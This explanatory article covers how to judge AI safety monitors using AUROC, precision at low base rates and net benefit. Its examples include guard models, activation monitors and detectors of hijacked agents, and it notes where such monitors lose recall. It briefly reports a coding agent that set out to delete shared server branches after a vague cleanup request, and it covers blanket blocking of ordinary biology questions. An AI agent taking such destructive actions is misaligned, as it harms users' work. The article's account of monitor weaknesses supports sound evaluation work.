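# Net benefit versus discrimination for AI risk flags that trigger interventions

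## What is an AI risk flag and what happens when it fires?

An AI risk flag is a signal that an automated monitor raises when something passing through an AI system looks harmful enough to act on. The monitor is a program, often a language model, that gives each case a monitor score, which is higher when the case is more likely to be harmful. A case can be a user's request, a model's reply, a command that an AI agent is about to run, or an account's recent activity. The developer sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any case that scores at or above it. The flag then triggers an intervention, such as withholding the reply or suspending the account.

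Researchers often judge such monitors by discrimination, which is how well the score ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. A developer who turns on a monitor expects that acting on its flags will do more good than harm. Whether it does depends partly on discrimination, but also on how rare harm is, where the threshold is set and how the intervention affects the people who receive it. Net benefit, a measure from medical statistics, quantifies this balance of good and harm.

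### From score to consequence

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

Suppose a monitor scores this command 0.83 before it runs, and the threshold is 0.5 (both numbers are invented). The monitor in auto mode, a feature Anthropic built to stop commands of this kind, outputs only yes or no, but such an output is usually based on a number. Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts for other models, outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the probability that a model of this type assigns to that word as its score. Once developers have the number, they can move the threshold.

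Since 0.83 exceeds 0.5, the monitor raises a flag, which triggers a denial and stops the command from running. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. Whether the denial helps depends on what the user meant, which isn't clear from the command. It saves other people's work if the user meant only the copies on their own machine, but it just adds a retry and perhaps a question if they wanted the shared branches gone. The score, threshold, flag and denial are the same in both cases.

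### What each intervention costs when the flag is wrong

Blocking an output is the bluntest option. A user with a legitimate request loses the answer and either rewrites the prompt or gives up. Chu and colleagues, who work at a Taiwanese telecom company's laboratory, report from their own deployments that false flags can substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. Even a flag that doesn't lead to a block can delay a harmless request. OpenAI holds some requests about cybersecurity or biology for an additional automated check, after which the reply either continues or is replaced by the notice "This content can't be shown". After a run of risky-looking requests, the check may temporarily apply to all of the account's requests, on any subject.

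A false flag can do much less harm when the intervention is denying an agent's action. According to Anthropic, a false flag in auto mode causes a single retry, in which the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. But after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user, and if no user is present it ends the process. So a third false flag in a row could end an overnight run, while one alone might delay it by only seconds. False flags presumably do cluster, since a task that needs one unusual command will often need several.

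Developers can also switch the request to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, went to the less capable GPT-5.2 if it looked like high-risk hacking. The user still gets an answer, so the harm from a false flag depends on how much worse the weaker model handles that request. The difference might be close to nothing for a routine question and very large for work that only the stronger model can do. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request, which is still in the conversation, may then trigger the same switch again. The trigger may even be text in a file or a search result that the user never typed.

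Anthropic accepted many false flags of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and rerouted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise monitor would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The blocks affected people with ordinary biology questions until an update in August 2026, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's testing.

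Restricting an account is more disruptive because it also blocks the person's harmless activity. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic exceeds certain thresholds of suspicious activity can temporarily lose access to the company's most cyber-capable models. If an organization doesn't give each user a separate identifier, the whole organization can lose access because of one user's activity. OpenAI acknowledges that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger the restriction. Customers who want access back before a seven-day period ends have to contact support.

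Another possible response is to escalate the case to a person, who reads it and decides. This takes the reviewer's time and attention, and attention may be scarcer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Tiredness could explain part of the drop, but each needless prompt also seems to make people slightly less likely to read the next one properly, without anyone noticing at the time.

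### Four outcomes and their rates

A case is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't. That gives four outcomes:

- A true positive is a harmful case that the monitor flags.
- A false negative, or miss, is a harmful case that it lets through.
- A false positive is a harmless case that it flags.
- A true negative is a harmless case that it lets through.

Two rates describe the monitor at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR), called recall in machine learning and sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The miss rate is 1 minus the TPR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Raising the threshold can lower the TPR and FPR but never raise them. The monitor's operating point is its TPR and FPR at the threshold in use.

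Two more quantities depend on the traffic. The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are truly harmful, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. A user who has just encountered a flag cares mostly about precision, which depends on the base rate as well as the operating point. The table shows results for one monitor, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, on 100,000 cases at three base rates.

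| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 9,000 | 900 | 90 |
| False negatives | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| False positives | 900 | 990 | 999 |
| True negatives | 89,100 | 98,010 | 98,901 |
| All flags | 9,900 | 1,890 | 1,089 |
| Precision | 91% | 48% | 8% |

The monitor is equally good in all three columns. The true positives shrink a hundredfold from left to right because there is less harm to find, while the false positives barely move, because nearly all the traffic was harmless to begin with. Writing *b* for the base rate:

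precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

At a base rate of 0.1%, the share of flags that are true is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%, which means roughly eleven false flags for every true one. That may be acceptable if each false flag causes a retry and each true one prevents a serious data leak, but it's much worse if each flag suspends an account.

Real base rates can be this low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A monitor with the table's rates (which are not OpenAI's) would be right in about 4% of its flags for suicidal thoughts and fewer than 1% of its flags for psychosis or mania. For half of the suicide flags to be correct at the same TPR, the FPR would have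 to fall from 1% to about 0.045%, or one false flag per 2,200 harmless messages. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Test sets tend to hide this because their builders include a large share of harmful examples. TWGuard, a guard model for Taiwanese Mandarin, reached a precision of 99.2% on a test set in which 20% of the prompts were unsafe. The set had 665 prompts, so the reported FPR of 0.2% means one false flag among about 530 safe prompts, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. Harmful prompts were much rarer in one of the sources Chu and colleagues used to build their data. Among 21,012 distinct prompts to a Taiwanese assistant, annotators found 48 unsafe ones, or about 0.23%, though they read only the 930 prompts that automatic scoring had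 picked out and may have missed some. At that base rate, TWGuard's precision would be close to 50%, even if the FPR of 0.2% is right.

All of these counts depend on what the developer defines as harmful. Anthropic counts a biology flag as false when the monitor fires on content outside the scope of its rules, and those rules cover "dual-use" work such as virology, which can serve medicine or weapons. If a vaccine researcher's virology question is flagged and sent to the weaker model, the flag therefore counts as a true positive, even though she meant no harm and lost the better answer. The counts also depend on local norms. Chu and colleagues reviewed 21 false positives from another guard model, Qwen3Guard, and found that 18 concerned politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Those flags were false by the standards of the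 Taiwanese annotators, but other annotators might have upheld some of them.

Published enforcement figures rarely fill in the four cells. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful ones. The ratio of successful appeals to bans, about 0.4%, is not a false-positive rate, because the denominator of that rate is all harmless accounts. At best, the ratio would measure how far precision falls short of 100%. It probably doesn't, because the number of appeals is only about 3.5% of the number of bans, and some wrongly banned people will never have appealed. The bans also rest on several grounds, including use from unsupported regions, so many may have had nothing to do with a risk score.

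### Does it rank well, are its probabilities right, and does acting on it help?

A monitor can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Discrimination is how well it ranks cases, usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Calibration is whether its probabilities are right. For example, 10% of the cases it scores at 10% should turn out harmful.

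*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses a thought experiment to show that a model's discrimination can stay the same while the decisions based on it change. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and doctors often use a threshold of 10% for choosing more extensive surgery. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the order of the patients would not change, so neither would the AUROC. But no patient would score above 1%, so using the 10% threshold would mean advising against extensive surgery even for a woman who almost certainly has cancer.

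A clinic may have to choose between a model that ranks patients better and one that gives more accurate probabilities. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the statistics of net benefit, cites a comparison of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat off. A clinic can't tell from those two facts which model to use, or whether to use either.

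Whether acting on the score helps depends on consequences, which neither ranking nor calibration measures. Van Calster and colleagues say that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model can guide decisions about surgery. To support that conclusion, an evaluation has to account for the harm of missing a tumour and the harm of an unnecessary operation.

The tools for doing so come mostly from medicine, where risk scores have long triggered biopsies and treatments. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recounts that Vickers and Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis in 2006 because discrimination and calibration did not directly measure clinical value, and a full decision analysis was too unwieldy for routine work. Their method calculates a model's net benefit, which rises with true positives and falls with false positives,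 and compares it with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one.

The threshold determines the weight given to a false positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A developer who blocks every request with at least a 20% chance of being harmful is likewise treating a missed harmful request as four times as bad as a blocked harmless one, even if nobody at the company has worked out the ratio.

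## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a monitor's TPR against its FPR at every possible threshold. In an invented example, a monitor gives four harmful cases the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless cases the scores 0.85, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. With the threshold above 0.95, the monitor flags nothing, and lowering the threshold past each score adds one flag.

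| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The curve plots FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, starting at the bottom left. As the threshold drops, the curve rises by a quarter at each harmful case and moves right by a fifth at each harmless one. The area under it is made up of five columns, one for each harmless case. Each column's height is the share of harmful cases that score higher than that harmless case. The heights are 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, so the area is 3.75/5, or 0.75.

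Counting pairs gives the same number. Four harmful and five harmless cases make 20 pairs. The harmful case at 0.95 outscores all five harmless ones, those at 0.80 and 0.60 outscore four each, and the one at 0.30 outscores two. So 15 of the 20 pairs are correctly ordered, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a monitor that put every harmful case above every harmless one would get 1.

### Scale, base rate and cost

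AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all nine scores would turn 0.95 into about 0.90 and 0.30 into 0.09, but their order would not change, so AUROC would stay at 0.75. Any other change that preserves the order, such as dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100, would also leave AUROC the same.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose the traffic contains 1,000 copies of each harmless case. There are now 20,000 pairs, of which 15,000 are in the right order, and the ROC curve is unchanged. But precision at a threshold of 0.60 has fallen from 75% to 0.3%.

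Something similar happens with real monitors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors meant to flag when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, with attacks making up 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, its estimated precision was 0.4%. These figures imply an FPR of roughly 20%, which can't be worked out from the AUROC alone. Another detector ranked cases better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 24% at the 2% attack rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks at a threshold meant to catch 80%.

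AUROC also leaves out how serious each error is. Every wrongly ordered pair lowers it by the same amount, whether the harmful case is a rude joke or a stolen customer database, and whether the intervention is a retry or an account suspension.

### Most of the area is at false-positive rates nobody would deploy

Because the graph is one unit wide, AUROC equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. FPRs below 1% get only one hundredth of the weight in that average. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning's Razor* that safety filters often have to operate below 1%, since a filter with a 10% FPR blocks one in ten legitimate queries. In principle, a monitor could catch nothing until its FPR reached 1% and everything after that, and still have an AUROC of 0.99. An AUROC therefore has to exceed 0.99 to guarantee, on its own, that the monitor catches anything at a 1% FPR.

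This means a monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse one to deploy. Suppose a second monitor scores the same nine cases and ranks one harmless case first, then all four harmful cases, then the other four harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.80, against 0.75 for the first monitor. But it can't catch any harmful cases without a false flag, while the first monitor can catch one. When two monitors' ROC curves cross, which one is better depends on the operating point the developer chooses.

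In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) compare two models that coding agents built to predict late flights, with AUROCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471. They imagine a team that sees a million cases a month, of which 1% are positive. The team can review only a limited number, so it reviews those with the highest scores. It loses $10 on each false alarm and $100 on each miss. The FPRs below follow from the counts.

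| Cases reviewed each month | Approximate FPR | Positives caught, AUROC 0.7695 | Positives caught, AUROC 0.7471 | Gain from the higher-AUROC model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 562 | 603 | −$4,501 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 1,351 | 1,287 | $7,031 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3,714 | 3,462 | $27,665 |

At 5,000 reviews, the model with the higher AUROC catches 41 fewer positives. The team does the same number of reviews either way, so each lost positive adds both a miss and a false alarm, which together cost $110. At the larger capacities, the model with the higher AUROC catches more positives. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka call the costing illustrative, and they selected and scored both models on the same flights. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the reversal, because there are a million of those flights, half of them late. But one pair of models is little evidence of how often such reversals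 happen.

A monitor with a high AUROC can also miss a performance target even when no ROC curves cross. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) evaluates monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. On 762 requests unlike those seen before, a monitor that combined activations with observable signals had an AUROC of 0.943. At a threshold certified to keep the FPR within 5%, it caught 71% of the positives, short of the 80% requirement set beforehand. Part of the gap arose because the certification was conservative, with an actual FPR of only 2.1%. But even at the threshold certified for 10%, the monitor caught only 77%. At the 5% setting, it still caught about eight percentage points more than a monitor without the activations.

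### Scores near 0 and 1

Some monitors lose most of their recall at a low FPR because of the way they produce their scores. Chegini and colleagues compared language models that write out their reasoning before a verdict with the same models answering directly. A fine-tuned safety classifier that reasoned first caught 77% of unsafe content at its default threshold of 0.5, with an FPR of 15%. When they raised the threshold to bring the FPR down to 1%, it caught 13.8%, compared with 40.0% when it answered directly. Reasoning generally improved accuracy and AUROC, so a developer comparing AUROCs would often have picked the version that did worse at a low FPR.

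This seems to happen because the model becomes more confident as it reasons, even when it is wrong. In one example, the probability it assigned to "unsafe" for a harmless input rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Its mistakes can then score as high as its correct detections, so no threshold can separate them. Reasoning sometimes helps, though. On a set of questions about COVID-19, one model detected 71% of unsupported answers at a 1% FPR with reasoning and 27% without, because it made few false-positive errors there to begin with.

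Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reports a more extreme case, in which 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons about text and images were at 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na tested one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, and the paper proposes a rival design, but the result is consistent with what Chegini and colleagues found with other models.

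A loss of that size can arise when a guard gives many cases the same score. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. If the developer wants an FPR of 1%, they have to pick a tenth of the flagged cases at random, because the scores don't distinguish between them. Recall then falls from 80% to 8%, even though the guard's AUROC is 0.85, with ties counted as half.

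Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 causes similar trouble, because the model tends to use only a few values. Chegini and colleagues found that these stated numbers ranked cases much as the model's token probabilities did, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model they ran with its reasoning switched off, the stated numbers caught only 10% of unsafe content at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 31% for the token probabilities, and caught none on five of the nine test sets.

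### What AUROC does guarantee

A low AUROC can rule a monitor out. Since the ROC curve never falls as it moves right, a monitor that reaches a certain TPR at a certain FPR has at least that TPR everywhere further along, which puts a minimum on the area. Turned around, this gives a ceiling:

TPR ≤ AUROC / (1 − FPR)

With an AUROC of 0.70, no threshold with an FPR of 1% can catch more than about 71% of harmful cases. A developer who needs to catch 90% at that FPR needs a better score rather than a different threshold.

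Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, prove a similar one-sided result for net benefit. They consider the area under the net benefit curve, which averages a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds. A higher AUROC raises the upper bound on this area but leaves the lower bound where it was. Writing *b* for the base rate and p₁ for the lowest threshold above zero, the lower bound is

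*b* × p₁ − (1 − *b*) × P

where P depends only on the thresholds. AUROC doesn't appear in it.

The theorem assumes that the model's scores lie between 0 and 1 and that both areas use the same set of thresholds, fixed in advance. Each threshold is weighted by the gap between it and the next, so thresholds that nobody would use also contribute. The theorem's AUROC is coarser than the usual one because it counts a harmful and a harmless case as correctly ordered if both fall between the same two thresholds. Chi and Birbil show that the bounds are tight, meaning some models reach them.

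They illustrate the result with a base rate of 50% and thresholds at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Their formula then limits the average net benefit to 0.355 at an AUROC of 0.7, 0.435 at 0.9 and 0.5 at 1, with a lower bound of −0.54 in each case. A perfect ranking can still have a negative average net benefit, though not one as low as −0.54. If a model ranks every case correctly but gives them all scores above 80%, it flags everything at every threshold, and its average net benefit is −0.14, compared with 0 for flagging nothing.

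Conversely, Chi and Birbil also show that a high average net benefit guarantees a high AUROC, so a developer who filters candidate scores by AUROC is unlikely to discard one that does well over a broad range of thresholds. The filter is less safe when only one strict threshold matters, as the flight example shows.

A team can also use AUROC to compare two scores on the same cases before deciding how to weigh false alarms against missed harms, or whether a flag will trigger a retry or a suspension. Since AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, the team can estimate it from a test set with a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic. This only works if the harmful and harmless cases in the test set each score as they would in deployment. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found that a detector's precision depended as much on the mix of harmless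 cases as on how rare attacks were. A monitor tested on recipes and holiday plans may rank cases well until security researchers start using the product, because their harmless requests look much more like attacks.

Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC against the charge that it misleads when the outcome is rare. They argue that it has a clear meaning and was never meant to weigh the harms of misclassification, which seems right. They also seem right to argue that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful, whether the outcome is rare or common.

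### Recall at a fixed FPR, and precision–recall curves

One remedy is to report the TPR at a fixed low FPR. The evaluator raises the threshold until no more than, for example, 1% of harmless cases are above it, then measures the share of harmful cases still above it. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, uses this as its main measure because false accusations of using AI can be unfair to writers, and non-native English writers may face more of them. It reports AUROC as a secondary measure and warns that a detector can have a decent AUROC but a TPR near zero at a low FPR.

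Measuring TPR at a fixed FPR of 1% avoids averaging over thresholds nobody would use, but it still leaves out the base rate and the costs. The hijack detector above would have the same TPR and FPR whether attacks were 2% or 0.1% of cases, but its precision would differ by a factor of about 19. The choice of 1% also needs a justification. Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUROC, the area under only the acceptable part of the curve, because neither the lowest tolerable TPR nor the highest tolerable FPR is constant. How many false positives are tolerable depends on how common the condition is and how many true positives come with them. The same objection applies to a fixed FPR of 1%, which may be too lax for account suspensions and needlessly strict for retries.

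A threshold set on one sample may also produce a different FPR on the next. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an activation monitor used an uncertified threshold meant to give an FPR of 10%. It caught 81% of positives, just above the required 80%, but its actual FPR was 11.4%.

Precision–recall curves reflect the base rate. They plot precision against recall (the TPR) at every threshold, so a large number of false flags shows up as low precision. Chegini and colleagues cite work recommending these curves for rare outcomes because the ROC curve can look deceptively good when harmless cases greatly outnumber harmful ones.

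But the area under the precision–recall curve depends on the test set's base rate. The ADNEX model for ovarian tumours had an AUROC of 0.91 and an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.89 among women of whom 49% had cancer. The hijack detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.23 when attacks were 2% of cases. The models' AUROCs are close, so most of the gap between 0.89 and 0.23 probably comes from the base rates. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka similarly warn that the average precision they report is not what an airline would see, because half the flights in their test data were late.

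Van Calster and colleagues advise against using the area under the precision–recall curve in place of AUROC. They argue that it has no clear interpretation and that it mixes discrimination with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of errors. It also ignores true negatives. Choosing between two points on the curve may mean choosing between more missed attacks and more blocked customers, and the curve provides no basis for that choice.

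### Which measures to publish

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., 2025, journal version) assesses 32 measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", which means that wrong probabilities can't score better on average than the correct ones. Second, it should either describe only statistical performance or fully account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score, a common summary of precision and recall, meets neither.

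The guidance recommends publishing four things:

- AUROC, for discrimination.
- A calibration plot, which compares the predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurred.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve.
- A plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for cases with and without the outcome.

Poor discrimination is a reason for the developers to look for better predictors. Poor calibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment, and may also mean they have misunderstood the setting in which they're using the model. Utility matters most to the people who make or live with the decisions, because it measures whether using the model improves those decisions on average. The plot of probabilities shows how far the two groups overlap. For Na's reasoning guard, it would have shown two spikes, at 0 and 1, so a developer could have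 seen immediately that there was almost no room to move the threshold.

Van Calster and colleagues also allow two descriptive pairs alongside the four, either TPR with FPR (in their terms, sensitivity and specificity) or precision with its counterpart for unflagged cases. They see little need to show the ROC curve because, in their experience, it adds nothing useful to AUROC and a measure of utility. That advice may not apply to AI monitors that must run at very low FPRs, because ROC curves can cross in that region, which is too narrow to affect AUROC much. Plotting FPR on a logarithmic axis, as Chegini and colleagues do, makes the region visible.

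The guidance assumes a model that outputs probabilities. A monitor that outputs only yes or no, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, has a single operating point, so there is no distribution of scores to plot. Its net benefit can be calculated from only the counts of true and false flags, the number of cases screened and the exchange rate between the two kinds of flag.

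## How is net benefit calculated?

A single case is worth flagging if the expected good outweighs the expected harm. The net benefit is the total good minus the total harm over all the traffic.

### The threshold probability

Suppose a monitor screens the commands a coding agent proposes and blocks any it flags. The developer values each outcome by the hours of work the user loses (the numbers are invented).

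| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | 1 hour lost | 41 hours lost |
| Harmless command | 2 hours lost | nothing lost |

A true flag saves 40 hours, because it avoids 41 hours of repairs but the block still takes one hour. A false flag wastes two hours on average, because a few agents stop until someone comes back to them. *Tailored Bayes* (Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for training medical models when some errors are worse than others, defines benefit and cost in the same way. The benefit is the difference between treating and not treating someone who has the disease, and the cost is the same difference for someone who doesn't.

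If a command has probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it saves 40 hours with probability *p* and wastes two hours with probability 1 − *p*. The flag is worth raising when

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × cost

which is the same as

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost / benefit

The right-hand side is the exchange rate, *w*, here 2/40, or 1/20. The threshold probability is the value of *p* that makes the two sides equal, where flagging and not flagging are equally good. Solving for *p* gives *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that probability, the expected saving and the expected waste are both about 1.9 hours. Flagging a command with a 10% chance of being harmful saves a net 2.2 hours on average, while flagging one with a 1% chance wastes about 1.6.

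This reasoning has a long history in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* describes a classic model by Pauker and Kassirer, which gives the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility.

The exchange rate and the threshold probability are easy to confuse because they're almost equal when both are small. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% implies that an untreated disease is considered 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, not 20 times. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016), a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. Nine of those ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the exchange rate is 1/9. The gap widens as the harm of a false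 flag grows relative to the benefit of a true one. If the two are equal, the exchange rate *w* is 1 and the threshold probability is 50%.

### From one case to all the traffic

A developer can apply the same benefit and cost to everything the monitor screens. With a base rate of *b*, a share TPR × *b* of all cases are harmful and flagged, and each of those brings the benefit. A share FPR × (1 − *b*) are harmless and flagged, and each of those incurs the cost. The average gain per case is therefore

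TPR × *b* × benefit − FPR × (1 − *b*) × cost

Dividing by the benefit of one true flag gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TPR × *b* − *w* × FPR × (1 − *b*)

In terms of counts, net benefit is the number of true flags minus *w* times the number of false flags, all divided by the number of cases screened. The version with rates is more useful when harmful cases are much more common in the test set than in real traffic, because the developer can put in the real base rate.

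Net benefit is measured in true flags per case screened, after a deduction for false flags. In the medical example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Many combinations of true and false flags give the same net benefit, just as many combinations of income and expenditure give the same profit. A negative net benefit means that the harm from false flags outweighs the benefit from true ones.

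Vickers and colleagues work through a hypothetical study of 100 men with raised levels of a protein linked to prostate cancer, of whom 25 have a dangerous cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of those 25. At an exchange rate of 1/9, giving all 100 men a biopsy has a net benefit of 25% − 75%/9, or 16.7%. Giving a biopsy only to the men with a positive marker has a net benefit of 22% − 50%/9, or 16.4%. Using the marker spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses three dangerous cancers, which at this exchange rate is as bad as 27 unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy is therefore slightly better than using the marker, even though the marker catches 88% of the dangerous cancers.

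The formula has no term for missed cases because it compares the monitor with flagging nothing, which would let every harmful output through. Each miss already lowers net benefit by reducing the number of true positives, so subtracting it as well would count it twice.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, see no obvious reason to consider only the people who receive treatment. They define a second net benefit for the untreated, which credits correct decisions not to treat and subtracts missed cases, and add it to the net benefit for the treated. This changes the values and can make a difference between two models easier to see on a graph. But at a given threshold probability, the model with the highest net benefit for the treated also has the highest for the untreated, so the choice of model stays the same.

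### Peirce, Vickers and Elkin

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed much the same measure in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which the journal *Science* published in 1884. Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019), in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, write it as

(profit × true positives − loss × false positives) / number of predictions

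Peirce called this the average profit per prediction. Dividing it by the profit from one true positive gives the net benefit. In the coding example, the profit is 40 hours and the loss is two hours, so Peirce's measure is in hours per command and net benefit is in true flags per command.

Peirce's version needs actual values for the profit and the loss, which doctors seldom have. Rárosi and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the loss from an unnecessary operation in most applications. In their 2006 paper, *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin instead took the ratio of loss to profit from the patient's threshold probability, as with the man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk. The formula needs no other information about the consequences, and its other inputs come from the data used to test the model.

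Vickers et al. (2023) describe the 2006 method as following a classic approach, with threshold probability as the key advance. That seems fair. The arithmetic is Peirce's, but without threshold probability, a team could not use it unless they could estimate the harm of a missed cancer in money or years of life.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent's monitor screens 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 0.1%. The scores of harmless and harmful outputs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but the mean for harmful outputs is 2.326 standard deviations higher, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. The exchange rate is still 1/20.

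If the developer accepts an FPR of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average harmless score. The monitor wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless outputs, or 4,995. The threshold is still 0.681 standard deviations below the average harmful score, so about 75 of the 100 harmful outputs exceed it. At 20 false flags to one true flag, the false flags cancel out about 250 true ones:

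75 − 4,995/20 ≈ −175

Dividing by 100,000 gives a net benefit of −0.00175 per output. The table leaves out that division, since the totals are easier to read.

| FPR | True flags | False flags | False flags ÷ 20 | Net benefit per 100,000 outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 4,995 | 250 | −175 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 999 | 50 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 0.22% | 30 | 222 | 11 | +19 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 100 | 5 | +17 | 18% |
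| 0.01% | 8 | 10 | 0.5 | +8 | 45% |

Every row has the same scores, ranking and AUROC. Only the threshold differs, and changing it moves the monitor's net benefit from well below zero to above zero.

The 5% setting saves about 3,000 hours, but its false flags waste 9,990, so the developer would do better to turn the monitor off. The wasted time is about two and a half times the 4,000 hours that a perfect monitor would save by blocking all 100 harmful outputs.

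The best threshold, at an FPR of about 0.22%, catches fewer than a third of the harmful outputs, because catching more would add too many false flags. Lowering the threshold until the FPR is 1% catches about 20 more harmful outputs but adds 777 false flags, which cancel out about 39 true ones. Raising the threshold until the FPR falls to 0.1% avoids 122 false flags, equivalent to about six true ones, but loses eight true flags.

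The best setting is the score at which an output's probability of being harmful equals the threshold probability. That score is 2.84 standard deviations above the harmless average. A harmful output is about 50 times as likely as a harmless one to have that score, but there are 999 harmless outputs for every harmful one. The odds that an output with that score is harmful are therefore 50 to 999, or about 1 to 20, which is a probability of 1/21. Outputs with lower scores are less likely to be harmful, so flagging them loses more than it gains on average. If the monitor's scores were accurate probabilities, the best setting would be to flag every output at or above 4.8%.

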